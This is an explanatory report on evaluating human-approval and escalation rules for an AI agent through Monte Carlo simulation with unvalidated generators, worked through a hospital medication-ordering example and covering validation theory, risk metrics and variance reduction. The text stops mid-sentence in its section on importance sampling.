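# Testing AI deployment policies in simulations that are plausible but not validated

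## What is being tested, and what makes a generator plausible?

A deployment policy is a rule that sets how an organisation releases and runs an AI system. It covers how much authority the system has, when a person must approve an action, when a problem goes to someone more senior, and when the organisation pauses the system or rolls it back to an earlier version. Organisations often have to choose a policy before they have any record of the system working in their own setting. They can still compare policies in a simulation, where a program called the synthetic generator produces artificial events, users, tool responses or AI behaviour to test each policy against.

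The policy is separate from the AI model it governs. The model proposes a next step, and the policy determines whether that step goes ahead, waits for a person's approval or is blocked. An organisation can change the policy without changing the model. Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, uses "policy" more broadly, for any rule that maps a situation to an action, but the paper's worked example shows the same separation. Two policies use the same observations and the same predictions about what will happen next, but one always takes the aggressive action and the other always takes the cautious one. A test of predictive accuracy alone would score them the same. Duffey also counts approval gates, escalation rules and overrides as parts of the policy, so the effect of having a person in the loop is something to test rather than assume.

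Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent, a model that can act through software as well as answer questions, to enter the medication orders its doctors dictate. It is choosing between two rules. Under the first, a pharmacist approves every order. Under the second, the agent asks a pharmacist only when the drug is on a high-risk list, and files the rest itself. The first rule may be less safe than it looks, because it sends the pharmacist some 300 requests a day, and someone approving that many may not read many of them. The hospital has never run an agent like this, so it doesn't know how often one would get an order wrong there, or how its pharmacists would behave on the 250th request of a shift.

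A simulated test of the two rules needs a policy (one rule or the other), a generator, some rollouts and a score. The generator supplies the orders, the agent's mistakes and the pharmacist's decisions. A rollout is one simulated run, such as thirty days of orders. The score summarizes many rollouts as a single number, such as the violation probability or the tail loss. The violation probability is the share of rollouts that break a stated limit, such as "no harmful order reaches a patient". The tail loss, known in finance as conditional value at risk, is the average loss over the worst fixed share of rollouts. The hospital could connect the real agent to the test and simulate only its surroundings, or it could simulate the agent too, as just an error rate.

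### Why the real data is missing

A new system has no logs of its own yet. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, list the usual barriers to getting real data as cost, privacy rules and safety concerns. The hospital could ask a neighbouring hospital for its logs, but those would describe a different agent, software and staff. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) proposes a standard protocol for recording what happens when organisations deploy generative AI, with the results collected in a shared public database that others could consult before deploying a system. That would help, but even a good log records only what happened under the rule then in force. A year of logs from a hospital that approves everything doesn't show how carefully a pharmacist reads when only twenty requests come in a day.

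The failures that matter most are also rare, so it takes a long time to measure how often they happen. If an agent fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. The hospital therefore needs about 30,000 orders without a harmful error to say with 95% confidence that such errors occur in fewer than one order in 10,000. At 300 orders a day, that takes 100 days, and if the vendor replaces the model on day 60, the earlier orders are evidence about a different system.

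Those hundred days would also be live, so real patients would bear the risk that the count was meant to measure. This problem arose in medicine before it arose with AI agents. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* (Parvinian, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2019) reviews the testing of bedside devices that automatically adjust drugs, fluids or ventilation based on a patient's readings. Developers run the devices' controllers on simulated patients, partly because simulation covers conditions that may never come up in a clinical study or that could not be tried in one.

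The people who build the generator lack the same records. Liu and David observe that simulated data tends to be clean and well structured, and often lacks the noise, variability and rare events of real data. Simulation is most attractive where failures are rare and dangerous, but its builders also have the least data in those settings.

### Kinds of generator

The simplest generator is a set of event probabilities chosen by hand, for example that the agent errs on one order in 1,000 and the pharmacist catches nine errors in ten. Anyone can read these assumptions and vary them on purpose, but hand-set rules are rigid and miss the more complicated things people do. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025), which surveys programs that imitate the users of interactive AI systems, reports the same strengths and weaknesses.

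Other generators are environment models trained on records of past interactions. Balog and Zhai credit such simulators with high predictive accuracy, but the simulators need a lot of data and do badly in situations unlike those in the records. A hospital that has never run an agent has no such records to train a simulator on.

A language model can play the people and tools in a simulation, such as the doctor who dictates an ambiguous order or the pharmacy database that answers the agent's query, without scripted replies. Balog and Zhai warn that such simulated users are prone to invented behaviour and are hard to hold to human limits on attention and reasoning. This is a problem for the hospital, because its choice depends on how a tired pharmacist behaves.

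Where logs exist, a developer can replay them with changes. For example, they could replay a real week of orders with ten wrong doses inserted. The detail is realistic because it comes from real records, but the log contains no answer if the agent under test asks a question that nobody asked at the time. Replay is also limited to the sessions that someone happened to record. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026), which deals with testing the computing platforms that serve AI agents, addresses this second limit by adding invented sessions to the recorded ones. The tester sets distributions for properties such as the depth of the agent's loops, the number of tool calls it makes at once and the delays, and the generator draws sessions from them. Invented and recorded sessions share one format, so both go through the same measurements.

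Many tests mix these kinds. Duffey's list of generators also includes curated suites of adversarial scenarios, which can show that a failure is possible but not how often it would happen.

### Plausible, calibrated, validated

A generator is plausible when informed people find its assumptions believable but nobody has compared its output with the real system. The assumptions include both the numbers and the structure, meaning which events, causes and responses the generator contains. *Validation and Trustworthiness of Multiscale Models of Cardiac Electrophysiology*, on computer models of the heart's electrical activity, puts evidence about equations and evidence about parameter values in one category because a model with doubtful equations or doubtful parameters earns little confidence, even if the other is sound.

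Parvinian and colleagues describe a case that fits the definition well. The developer of a controller for giving fluids varied the settings of an existing model of the circulation to produce 100 simulated patients with low blood volume. The developer looked over the spread of simulated readings to judge whether they were reasonable, and noted that the model left out urine excretion, which may affect how much fluid the body holds. All 100 patients could therefore look right to a physician even though the model lacked an ordinary way of losing fluid.

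Believable numbers can also differ widely. Suppose the agent in the hospital's generator makes a harmful error in one order in 1,000, and a pharmacist reviews every order and catches nine in ten of those errors. A thirty-day rollout contains 9,000 orders, so if the errors are independent, at least one harmful order reaches a patient in about 59% of rollouts. With an error rate of one in 10,000, the figure drops to about 9%. Pharmacists might find either rate believable. If the hospital's limit were 10%, the rule would pass under one plausible generator and fail by a wide margin under the other.

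A calibrated generator is one whose parameters someone has fitted to real data. Parvinian and colleagues class calibration as part of building a model and not as part of assessing it, although they found that developers regularly present a good fit as grounds for trust. Generators can be more or less calibrated. Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues (2024), in *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*, set out four ways of making simulated patients for a device trial:

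- build each one from a real patient's data;
- do that, then alter the results, for instance by adding a disease;
- fit probability distributions to real patients and draw new ones from them;
- assume the distributions, with ranges from the clinical literature.

Simulated patients from the last method are the least tied to data. The literature rarely reports how patient characteristics are correlated, so developers usually draw each one independently, and some of the resulting patients could not exist. The hospital would end up mixing methods, because it can fit the number and type of orders to its own pharmacy records but has only opinions about the agent's errors and the pharmacist's attention.

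A generator is validated for a stated use when someone has checked its predictions against real outcomes that were not used to build it. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (Pathmanathan, 2024), which explains guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, lists plausibility, calibration and validation as separate kinds of evidence about a model. The guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms and excludes those based purely on machine learning, so it does not cover a language model playing a pharmacist.

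Verification, a weaker check than validation, tests whether a program does what its designers specified. The two are easy to confuse when a simulator comes with an accuracy figure. *SynthTools* (2025), a framework that supplies simulated tools for developing agents, reports an audit in which 94% of the simulator's responses were correct, though a breakdown by type of check puts the overall figure at 86%. The checks cover whether a response has the right format and follows the simulated tool's rules. A simulated pharmacy database could pass all of them and still behave unlike any used in a real hospital.

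### Validation for a stated use

A generator can be valid only for a particular use. DoD (2024), the US Department of Defense's instruction on simulation, defines validation as determining how accurately a simulation represents the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". A statement of that use must specify the type of problem, how people will apply the simulation, and what kind of output they will take from it. Under *M&S for T&E Guidance 3.0*, from the department's operational testing office (DOT&E), a simulation officially approved for one application must go through the approval process again for each new use, although the earlier paperwork may shorten it.

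A generator can be right about one quantity and wrong about another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a simulator may be accurate for average throughput and inaccurate for the longest delays, and gives a toy example with seven real delays and seven simulated ones. The median is 14 in the real set and 15 in the simulated set, but the 95th percentile is 42.5 in the real set and only 28.4 in the simulated one. Someone could use that simulator to plan for a typical day, but would badly underestimate the worst delays if they used it to set a safety limit. Similarly, the hospital's generator might forecast the pharmacists' workload very well and be no use for estimating harmful orders.

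People often reuse a model for a new purpose without checking it again. Parvinian and colleagues trace the reuse of one model of how blood pressure responds to the drug sodium nitroprusside. Several groups modified it to test whether their controllers could handle patients who were unusually sensitive or insensitive to the drug, but they rarely offered evidence that the model still responded realistically across the new range of settings.

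Some uses require very little of a generator. *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (2026) describes software that writes statistical analyses and then tests them on invented datasets with known flaws planted in them. The invented data has the same columns as the real data but isn't designed to match its variation. This is enough to test whether an analysis catches a planted flaw, but not to estimate how common such flaws are.

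Someone may also have checked some parts of a generator but not others. Pathmanathan and colleagues point out that a simulated trial with well-validated patients and devices may still be unreliable if the step that turns their output into clinical outcomes is unvalidated. Their list of possible checks includes comparing a simulated clinician with independent data, but they knew of no one who had done it. This gap matters more for AI deployment than it did for implants, because so many deployment policies are rules about when a person steps in. In the hospital's generator, the choice between the two rules depends most on the simulated pharmacist, which is also the part with the least precedent in medicine.

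Validation is a matter of degree, even when there are outcomes to check against. *Validation of population-based disease simulation models* treats it as the continuing collection of evidence for an intended use, which nobody should regard as entirely complete. The hospital is far from validating its generator in this sense. Its staff find the generator believable, but only the order volumes come from hospital records, and the rest are guesses. Duffey suggests reading results from a weakly calibrated generator as "bounds under stated assumptions". But a bound requires a reason to think the truth lies on one side of it, and the hospital has none, because the 59% and the 9% came from the same generator with one number changed. This leaves open what anyone may conclude about deployment from a generator that is only plausible.

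## What can a model that has not been validated be used for?

Military analysts have worked with models like the hospital's generator for decades. In *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, written at the policy research organisation RAND, Hodges (1991) observed that the central models of combat were almost entirely unvalidated and that most would stay that way. Analysts often used them anyway, and he thought they could do so fruitfully, so he worked out which uses are logically sound. By a "bad model" Hodges means one that its analyst finds realistic enough, but that either conflicts with some of the data or is conjectural, with no data to test it. A plausible generator is a bad model of the conjectural kind.

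Hodges lists six legitimate uses and a condition for each. The hospital examples are added here.

| Use | Condition | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of data | The summaries are accurate, or people keep better records because of the model | Pharmacists start timing their reviews because the generator needs the figure |
| Running part of an automatic system | The system works when someone measures its real performance | A crude forecast of order volumes sets the staff rota, and managers check actual waiting times |
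| Arguing a fortiori | Reality differs from the model only in ways that strengthen the conclusion | A rule fails even with a pharmacist who never tires |
| Prompting ideas | Evidence from outside the model supports any idea that people act on | An odd result about late orders sends someone to look at the night shift |
| Selling an idea | The seller believes the benefits are real and states the model's limits | A demonstration shows the board how an approval queue works |
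| Training people | The trainees learn the intended behaviour, even if the model is unrealistic | Trainees see far more wrong orders than they would at work |

A bad model may still be useful inside an automatic system. Hodges' example is a program that schedules repairs for the US Air Force. It assumed that parts fail more predictably than decades of data show, but early results from one depot suggested that it scheduled repairs as advertised, and people could check that without trusting the model. Hodges argues that nobody should test such a system against its own model, because the model satisfies all the system's assumptions and so makes the test as easy as possible. The hospital would make this mistake if it tuned an approval rule on its generator and then reported the rule's score on the same generator.

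As a source of ideas, a bad model "can suggest, but it cannot reveal truth". Most surprising outputs come from errors in the data or code, or from one arbitrary assumption. If inspection rules these out, the analyst has learned something about the assumptions but still has to check the result against the world. Hodges imagines a research team that draws up briefing charts with blanks for the numbers, hires his 15-year-old nephew to fill them in, and discards every set it can't explain. He thinks the remaining charts would have the same logical standing as the output of a combat model, because combat modellers also change their models until the output looks reasonable. The comparison doesn't fully apply to the hospital's 59%, which follows from its stated assumptions by arithmetic. But if the staff had adjusted those assumptions until the answer looked right, its plausibility would not be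 evidence that it was correct.

### Arguing from a favourable case

An a fortiori argument shows that a conclusion reached under favourable conditions holds all the more under real ones. Hodges gives the example of a colleague who used a combat simulation called JANUS, in which new weapons work as advertised. An exotic weapon would do worse in real combat than in JANUS, so the army can reject one that does badly in JANUS. A weapon that does well in JANUS might still fail in combat, so the same argument can't show that it is worth buying.

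The hospital can argue this way too. Suppose even a fully rested pharmacist catches at most nine in ten of the agent's harmful errors. If the agent makes such an error more often than about once in 8,500 orders, the chance that at least one harmful order reaches a patient during a thirty-day rollout of 9,000 orders exceeds the 10% limit, even with a pharmacist who reads every order and never tires. Fatigue would raise that chance, and sending the pharmacist only some of the orders can't lower it. So if the hospital has good reason to think the agent errs more often than that, it can reject both rules without knowing anything about fatigue. But it can't use this generator to show that the high-risk list is the better rule, because a pharmacist who never tires always catches at least as much by reading everything.

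The argument also assumes that errors are independent. If they come in bursts, perhaps because of one wrong entry in a drug database, the same average rate produces fewer but worse bad months, and the true violation probability could be under the limit. Hodges warns that a fortiori arguments get harder as a model gains parameters, because the true value of each unknown has to fall on the side that strengthens the conclusion. An analyst can check which side that is by changing numbers inside the model, but only if the model's only flaw is unknown numbers.

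### One model or many

*Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1993) separates two uses of models that people often confuse. In consolidative modelling, an analyst gathers what is known about a system into a single model and uses it to predict how the system will behave. In exploratory modelling, the analyst runs computational experiments to help reason about a very uncertain system.

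An earlier RAND note, *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992), blames this confusion for most of the trouble with large policy models. Digital wind tunnels and simulations of nuclear explosions are also very large, but they succeed because experiments can check their predictions. When experiments can't check a model, modellers tend to judge it by how much it includes, so it keeps growing. Bankes calls the result "only the illusion of realism". Generators built on language models are especially prone to this problem because they can supply endless lifelike but irrelevant detail. A simulated pharmacist may complain about the parking, for example, but that has no bearing on how many errors she catches.

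In exploratory modelling, a run is an experiment on the model, not a forecast. The analyst has no single true model to defend, so they can build several and look for conclusions that hold in every plausible one. They vary the model's numbers (a parameter sweep) and its structure. Testing only the highest and lowest value of each number isn't enough, because the outcome of a nonlinear model can jump somewhere in between. Nobody can run every plausible model, so the conclusions depend heavily on which ones the analyst picks. *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994) concludes that researchers should validate the research strategy instead of the model, by examining the choice of models, the sampling method, and the logic that leads from the runs to the conclusions.

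Bankes expects the final product to be an argument, possibly one that doesn't mention a computer at all. Suppose the hospital's staff run both rules over a wide range of agent error rates and notice that the error rate never affects which rule lets fewer harmful orders through. The reason is simple. Let h be the share of harmful errors that involve drugs on the high-risk list, c₂₀ the share a pharmacist catches when reading twenty orders a day, and c₃₀₀ the share caught when reading 300. Reviewing everything catches c₃₀₀ of all harmful errors, and reviewing the list catches h × c₂₀. The list is therefore the better rule when

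h × c₂₀ > c₃₀₀

and the error rate cancels out. If 80% of harmful errors involve listed drugs and a fresh pharmacist catches 90% of those, the list catches 72%. Reviewing everything is better only if a pharmacist with 300 orders a day still catches more than 72%. For this choice, at least, the hospital can stop arguing about the agent's error rate. It can instead plant wrong orders in a practice queue and count how many its pharmacists catch at each workload.

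### Robust decision making

Robust decision making turns this kind of exploration into a procedure for choosing a policy. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a RAND book on long-term policy. Conventional decision analysis starts from a model and a set of probabilities, then looks for the policy with the best expected result. *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems*, which combines exploratory modelling with robust decision methods, argues that this starting point is of limited use when an organisation's knowledge doesn't fit into an agreed model or probability distribution. Robust decision making starts from the policies and looks for the conditions that would make each one fail:

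1. **Propose some policies.** The hospital begins with its two rules.
2. **Run each policy over many futures.** A future is one combination of assumptions, such as an error rate, a value of h and a pharmacist who tires at a certain speed. Nobody has to say how likely each future is. Analysts often score a policy by its regret, meaning how much worse it does in a future than the best available policy would have done there.
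3. **Find the conditions under which each policy fails.** Reviewing everything does badly where pharmacists tire quickly. The list does badly where many harmful errors involve unlisted drugs.
4. **Revise the policies and run them again.** The new versions should do better in the futures where the old ones failed.

The hospital might try a third rule, under which the pharmacist reads every order on the list and a random tenth of the rest, or about 48 orders a day. The random sample would catch few errors, but it could reveal that the list is missing some dangerous drugs. A second round of runs would show that this would be slow. If the agent makes a harmful error on one order in 1,000, half of these errors involve unlisted drugs, and the pharmacist catches 90% of those in the sample, an error would be caught this way about every 74 days. Reading half of the unlisted orders would cut the wait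 to about 15 days, but the pharmacist would then have 160 orders a day to read, and fatigue might become a problem again. The hospital can keep revising the rule until the remaining failures are ones it can accept or has other reasons to rule out.

A policy that does well in 90% of the simulated futures doesn't have a 90% chance of doing well, because the analyst chose the futures. Adding more futures with tired pharmacists would change the percentage even though real pharmacists would be no more or less tired. The hospital still has to pick a rule, and if it picks one because that rule fails only in far-fetched futures, it is judging those futures to be unlikely. Robust decision making still requires that judgment but postpones it until people can see which futures matter to the choice. This is an advantage over requiring probabilities for everything at the start.

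### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

Hodges and Bankes both accept that some models can be validated. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that numerical models of natural systems cannot be. One reason is that natural systems are never closed, so something outside the model can always intervene. Their example is a person who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." If it rains and the person isn't home, the statement looks false, even though it truly described what the person meant to do.

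Their other reason is that any output could have come from more than one model. Inferring that a model is true because its predictions came true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The hospital could easily make this mistake. Suppose a year of logs shows that one order in 10,000 was harmful and reached a patient. An agent that errs once in 1,000 orders would produce this rate if pharmacists catch nine errors in ten, but so would an agent that errs once in 5,000 if they catch half. If the hospital stopped reviewing orders, the first agent would harm patients five times as often as the second. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that agreement with observations can only partly confirm a model.

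Some of the disagreement is about the word "validation". Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, defines it as showing that a model meets stated performance requirements for its intended use, not that the model is true. The modeller must specify the purpose, criteria and context beforehand. The National Academies' *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007) accepts that complex models can never be truly validated, only invalidated, and prefers the word "evaluation". This report uses a definition close to Rykiel's. The objection doesn't rule out validation in that sense, because a generator can forecast pharmacists' workloads well enough to plan shifts without being true. But it is a reason not to assume that the generator will do as well with a new model, a new rule or a different hospital.

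Hodges and Dewar, in *Is it you or your model talking?*, a 1992 RAND report, ask when validation is possible at all. Kell, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of stock assessment methods*, a paper on estimating fish populations, give their four requirements:

- people can observe and measure the situation;
- they can collect enough informative data about it;
- its structure stays constant over time;
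- it also stays constant when conditions that the model leaves out vary.

The hospital has trouble with all four. Some harmful orders are discovered late or never, and rare errors yield little data. The vendor may replace the agent's model, and a new ward manager might change how people work. In *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, Bigelow and Davis (2003) likewise call validation relatively straightforward when the theory is settled and the data are reliable, but note that planners often have neither.

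In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), the economist Charles Manski argues that analysts often give policymakers exact predictions that rest on weakly supported assumptions. Stronger assumptions produce more precise conclusions but make them less credible. He recommends that analysts report the range of outcomes that follows from assumptions they can defend. If the hospital can't rule out either of its two error rates, it should report a violation probability of 9% to 59%, or a wider range if other assumptions are in doubt. Exploratory modelling fits this advice, provided the analyst doesn't narrow the range to get a tidier answer.

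### Credible worlds

People seem to learn things from models that nobody has tested. The economist Robert Sugden tries to explain how in *Credible Worlds* (2000). One of his examples is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of housing, in which households of two groups move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. The board ends up sharply segregated even when each household would be content in a mixed area. Schelling didn't fit the board to any real city. Sugden thinks readers draw conclusions from it as they might from a few real cities to others. If mild preferences produce segregation in the imaginary cities, they may be doing so in real ones. The inference is stronger when the imaginary world is more credible, meaning that it could be real given what people know about how the world works.

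This describes well what a hospital might learn from a generator in which pharmacists read less carefully as requests pile up. The staff recognise the mechanism and start to suspect that it operates in their own pharmacy. They are right only if the same cause is at work there and nothing, such as a second check by a nurse, cancels it. A simulation can be credible without meeting either condition. Simulated patients can look credible even when they never lose fluid as urine, as in the fluid study. A language model makes the problem worse because it can write a convincing pharmacist even when the underlying causes are wrong.

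### What each kind of claim needs

One plausible case is enough to show that something could happen. For example, extra approvals at the hospital could make patients less safe. If a pharmacist who must review 300 orders a day catches only half of the harmful errors, reviewing every order catches fewer of them than using the list, which catches 72% in the example above. Bankes makes the general point that a single plausible model can refute a mistaken common-sense argument. The example doesn't show that the hospital's own pharmacists behave this way, but it does show that the hospital can't assume extra approvals will make patients safer.

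A claim about how often something will happen needs a generator validated for that quantity. Running a million rollouts would give the 59% to another decimal place, but that figure would still be wrong if the agent's real error rate is one in 10,000.

The hospital can claim that a policy is robust only if the real system lies inside the set of possibilities it explored. Suppose its test with planted errors shows that pharmacists catch 80% of them even at 300 orders a day. Reviewing everything then lets through 20% of harmful errors and the list lets through 28%, so reviewing everything does better at every error rate in the sweep. But doctors who know that a pharmacist will read every order may dictate less carefully. If this raises the number of harmful errors by half, reviewing everything lets through 30 for every 28 that get past the list, and the list becomes the better policy. A wider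 sweep over error rates wouldn't have revealed this, because the agent erred equally often under both rules in every version of the generator. The hospital would have had to learn it from someone who knows how doctors dictate.

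## How is a deployment policy run against a generator?

Even with a good generator, a tester can get a misleading answer by running or scoring the test badly. Duffey sets out a full procedure under the name MAP-AI (Monte Carlo Alignment for Policy). Monte Carlo methods estimate a quantity by simulating it many times with random inputs. Each MAP-AI rollout has three steps:

1. The generator draws a world, meaning everything the policy doesn't control, such as how the environment behaves and which tools work. At the hospital, one world might be a month in which the drug database goes down on the ninth day and a pharmacist is off sick.
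2. The policy acts in that world for a fixed number of steps. At each step it picks an action using only the information available so far.
3. The tester scores the whole run. The score has a utility, U, which is a number for how good the outcome was, and a yes or no on whether the run broke a stated limit. The loss is the utility with its sign reversed.

The tester repeats this n times with fresh worlds and works out three estimates:

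expected utility ≈ (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

violation probability ≈ (number of rollouts that break the limit) / n

tail loss ≈ average loss over the worst α × n rollouts

Here α is the share of rollouts that counts as the tail, often 5%. A policy is admissible only if its violation probability is at most ε and its tail loss is at most κ. Expected utility matters only for choosing among the policies that pass.

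A hospital may not know how to weigh a delayed order against a wrong one, so Duffey lets the tester draw those weights at random, as well as the simulated world. The tester then has to state what was random and what was fixed. Duffey also wants every candidate policy to face the same conditions, including the same human oversight rules. The hospital can't keep those rules the same because it is comparing them, but it can hold fixed how its simulated pharmacist responds to a given workload.

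### Two policies over twenty steps

Duffey's worked example is small enough to check by hand. A system starts in a normal state and runs for 20 steps. At each step it has a 2% chance of entering an adverse state, which it never leaves. A bold policy earns 1.2 for each normal step and a cautious policy earns 1.0. Both lose 2 for each adverse step, and the bold policy loses a further 10 on entering the adverse state. A run breaks the limit if its total is −40 or less.

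If k of the 20 steps are adverse, and k is at least 1, the totals are:

bold: 1.2 × (20 − k) − 2k − 10 = 14 − 3.2k

cautious: (20 − k) − 2k = 20 − 3k

The bold policy's total reaches −40 when k is 17 or more, so the adverse state must begin in one of the first four steps, which has a chance of 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. The cautious policy's total reaches −40 only when all 20 steps are adverse, which has a 2% chance. Its total is then exactly −40, so the cautious policy would never break a limit that is broken only by totals below −40.

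The chance that step t is adverse is 1 − 0.98ᵗ. Summing this over 20 steps gives an average of 3.713 adverse steps, and the chance of entering the adverse state at all is 33.2%. The bold policy's expected utility is therefore 24 − 3.2 × 3.713 − 10 × 0.332, or about 8.80, and the cautious policy's is 20 − 3 × 3.713, or about 8.86.

Duffey estimated the same quantities with 200,000 rollouts of each policy. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals where the paper prints them.

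| | Exact value | Estimate from rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Bold: expected utility | 8.795 | 8.753 |
| Bold: violation probability | 7.763% | 7.818% (7.697–7.916%) |
| Bold: tail loss, worst 5% | 47.414 | 47.443 (47.358–47.531) |
| Cautious: expected utility | 8.862 | 8.874 |
| Cautious: violation probability | 2.000% | 2.035% (1.973–2.089%) |
| Cautious: tail loss, worst 5% | 37.576 | 37.604 (37.519–37.690) |

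The estimates agree with the exact values to within sampling error, so the simulation does what its designer specified. This is verification in the sense used earlier. The example can't be validated because it doesn't model any real system.

Duffey's example shows that two policies with nearly the same expected utility can carry very different risks. But the cautious policy also has the higher expected utility, so someone who compared only expected utility would still have picked it. Duffey also describes an agent that can act, escalate to a person or abort, where the policy with the higher expected utility fails the risk limits. The paper gives no figures for this case.

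The tail loss needs careful calculation because many runs of a simulation often have the same loss. The formula printed in the paper averages every loss at or above the cutoff for the worst 5%. In the example, ties at the cutoff mean that this covers about 5.9% of the bold policy's runs, and the average is 46.8. Averaging exactly the worst 5% gives 47.4, which matches the published estimate, so Duffey's code seems to have used the exact version. The difference can be much larger. *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions* (Oliveira, 2026) gives a case with an 80% chance of losing nothing, a 15% chance of losing 10 and a 5% chance of losing 50. The average over the worst 10% is 30, but the average of all losses at or above the cutoff is only 20. The printed formula can understate the tail loss but never overstate it, because the extra runs it includes are the mildest in the tail.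 *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* derives the measure's properties for discrete losses like these, which are common in models built from scenarios and finite samples.

### Setting and applying the ceilings

The paper rejects the bold policy and admits the cautious one without giving values for ε or κ. Any violation ceiling between about 2.1% and 7.7% would give the same result. Duffey leaves the ceilings to the institution and notes that a small change in one can change which policies pass.

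Whether a policy passes can also depend on which number the tester compares with the ceiling. With a ceiling of 2.05%, the cautious policy passes on its estimate of 2.035% but fails on the upper end of its interval, 2.089%. Duffey allows either choice as long as the tester records it. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deciding when a company's AI agent is fit for deployment, requires the upper confidence bound to be below the ceiling in its tail-loss test, so running too few rollouts makes it harder to pass. It also requires the organisation to fix the loss function, the size of the tail, the ceiling and the confidence level before looking at the results. Otherwise, a hospital that had already seen a violation probability of 7.8% might set the ceiling at 8% so that the policy passes.

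The same framework requires reporting how many observations the tail estimate uses. With 200,000 rollouts, the worst 5% contains 10,000 runs, but with 200 it contains only ten, so one more very bad run could change the average a lot.

If no candidate passes, MAP-AI escalates the decision to a person or aborts. If several pass, it ranks them by a priority order set in advance, breaks ties by a fixed rule and saves a record that lets someone else replay the choice. An auditor can use the record to check that the organisation followed its own rule, but not to check the generator's assumptions, because the record would look just as orderly if the 2% in the generator should have been 10%.

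### What a confidence interval leaves out

MAP-AI's default confidence interval comes from a bootstrap. The tester draws n results at random from the n rollouts, allowing repeats, and recalculates the estimate. The tester repeats this many times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of these estimates.

This method doesn't work when no rollout fails, because every resample then contains no failures and the interval runs from zero to zero. Duffey recommends other intervals for violation probabilities when n is modest, including the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution and gives a sensible upper limit even with no failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses this interval for language models' failure rates on variations of school maths problems. Where a million tries produced no failures, it reports a failure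 rate between 0 and 0.00053%.

These intervals measure only sampling error, or how far an estimate might be from the value the same generator would produce over infinitely many rollouts. With 10,000 rollouts, the hospital's earlier figure of 59% would be precise to about one percentage point, and its 9% figure to about half a point. More rollouts would narrow both intervals but would not show which of the two error rates behind the figures is right.

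Simulation researchers call this other source of error input uncertainty. *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (2020) warns that it can overwhelm the sampling error and that ignoring it may lead to "unfounded confidence". When an input comes from real data, one way to include this uncertainty is to resample that data as well as the rollouts. Another, from *Optimization-based Quantification of Simulation Input Uncertainty via Empirical Likelihood* (2017), is to reweight the data to find the highest and lowest answers it reasonably allows.

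Suppose the hospital plants 50 wrong orders in a practice queue and its pharmacists catch 45. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for their catch rate runs from about 78% to 97%. If the agent errs once in 1,000 orders, the violation probability could be anywhere from 26% to 86%. That range is much wider than one point either side of 59%, and it still relies on an assumed error rate for the agent. The hospital has no data on that rate to resample. *READY or Not* calls for any risk figure that depends on a single assumed review-success rate to be reported as conditional on that assumption. The same should apply to an assumed error rate.

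### Giving both policies the same luck

When two policies run in separate random worlds, one may do better simply because it drew easier worlds. MAP-AI therefore recommends common random numbers, which means testing both policies on the same random draws. The variance of the difference between two scores X and Y is

var(X − Y) = var(X) + var(Y) − 2 × cov(X, Y)

If a world that is hard for one policy is also hard for the other, the covariance is positive and the comparison becomes more precise.

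The two-policy example shows how much shared draws can help. The cautious policy's true lead in expected utility is 0.066. With 200,000 independent rollouts of each policy, the standard error of the estimated lead (its typical sampling error) is 0.068, so about one such test in six would put the policies in the wrong order. Shared draws reduce the standard error to 0.013, because most of the variation comes from adverse steps that lower both policies' utility by the same amount. It would take about 27 times as many independent rollouts to match that precision.

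Duffey's rollouts were almost certainly independent. The published lead of 0.121 is 0.055 too high, which is an ordinary error for independent rollouts but would be about four standard errors with shared draws.

Starting both runs from the same random seed is often not enough to keep their random draws matched. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* that most disease simulations take all their random numbers from a single stream. Once one run uses a number that the other doesn't, later numbers go to different decisions in the two runs. This would happen early in the hospital simulation. If the first order is for an unlisted drug, the simulation draws a number under full review to decide whether the pharmacist catches an error, but draws none under the list rule. The remedy is to give each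 kind of decision its own stream and each simulated person a fixed place in it. The agent's 412th order then gets the same draw under both rules. In some of their applications, Klein and colleagues needed less than a tenth as many simulations for the same precision.

The method also works for language models, which choose each next word or word fragment partly at random. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) ran the models they were comparing from the same seed. This let them reach the same conclusions on standard benchmarks with up to 75% fewer samples. They expect the largest benefit when the models are similar, such as two versions of one model.

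Sharing draws doesn't change the expected difference between two scores, but it can change how often one policy beats the other. Corvelo Benz and colleagues showed that it can also change how several models rank when people compare the models' answers in pairs, however many answers they compare. In the two-policy example, the bold policy has the higher total in 67% of rollouts with shared worlds and 71% with independent ones. A tester who reports a win rate therefore has to say how they paired the runs. The win rate is also a poor basis for choosing between these two policies, because the bold policy usually wins by 4 and loses by more than 6.

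### Estimating rare failures

Plain rollouts are an expensive way to measure rare events. To estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million, Kim and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about ten million runs. Importance sampling reduces the number. The tester draws worlds from a different distribution, Q, in which failures are more common, and corrects for this by giving each rollout a weight:

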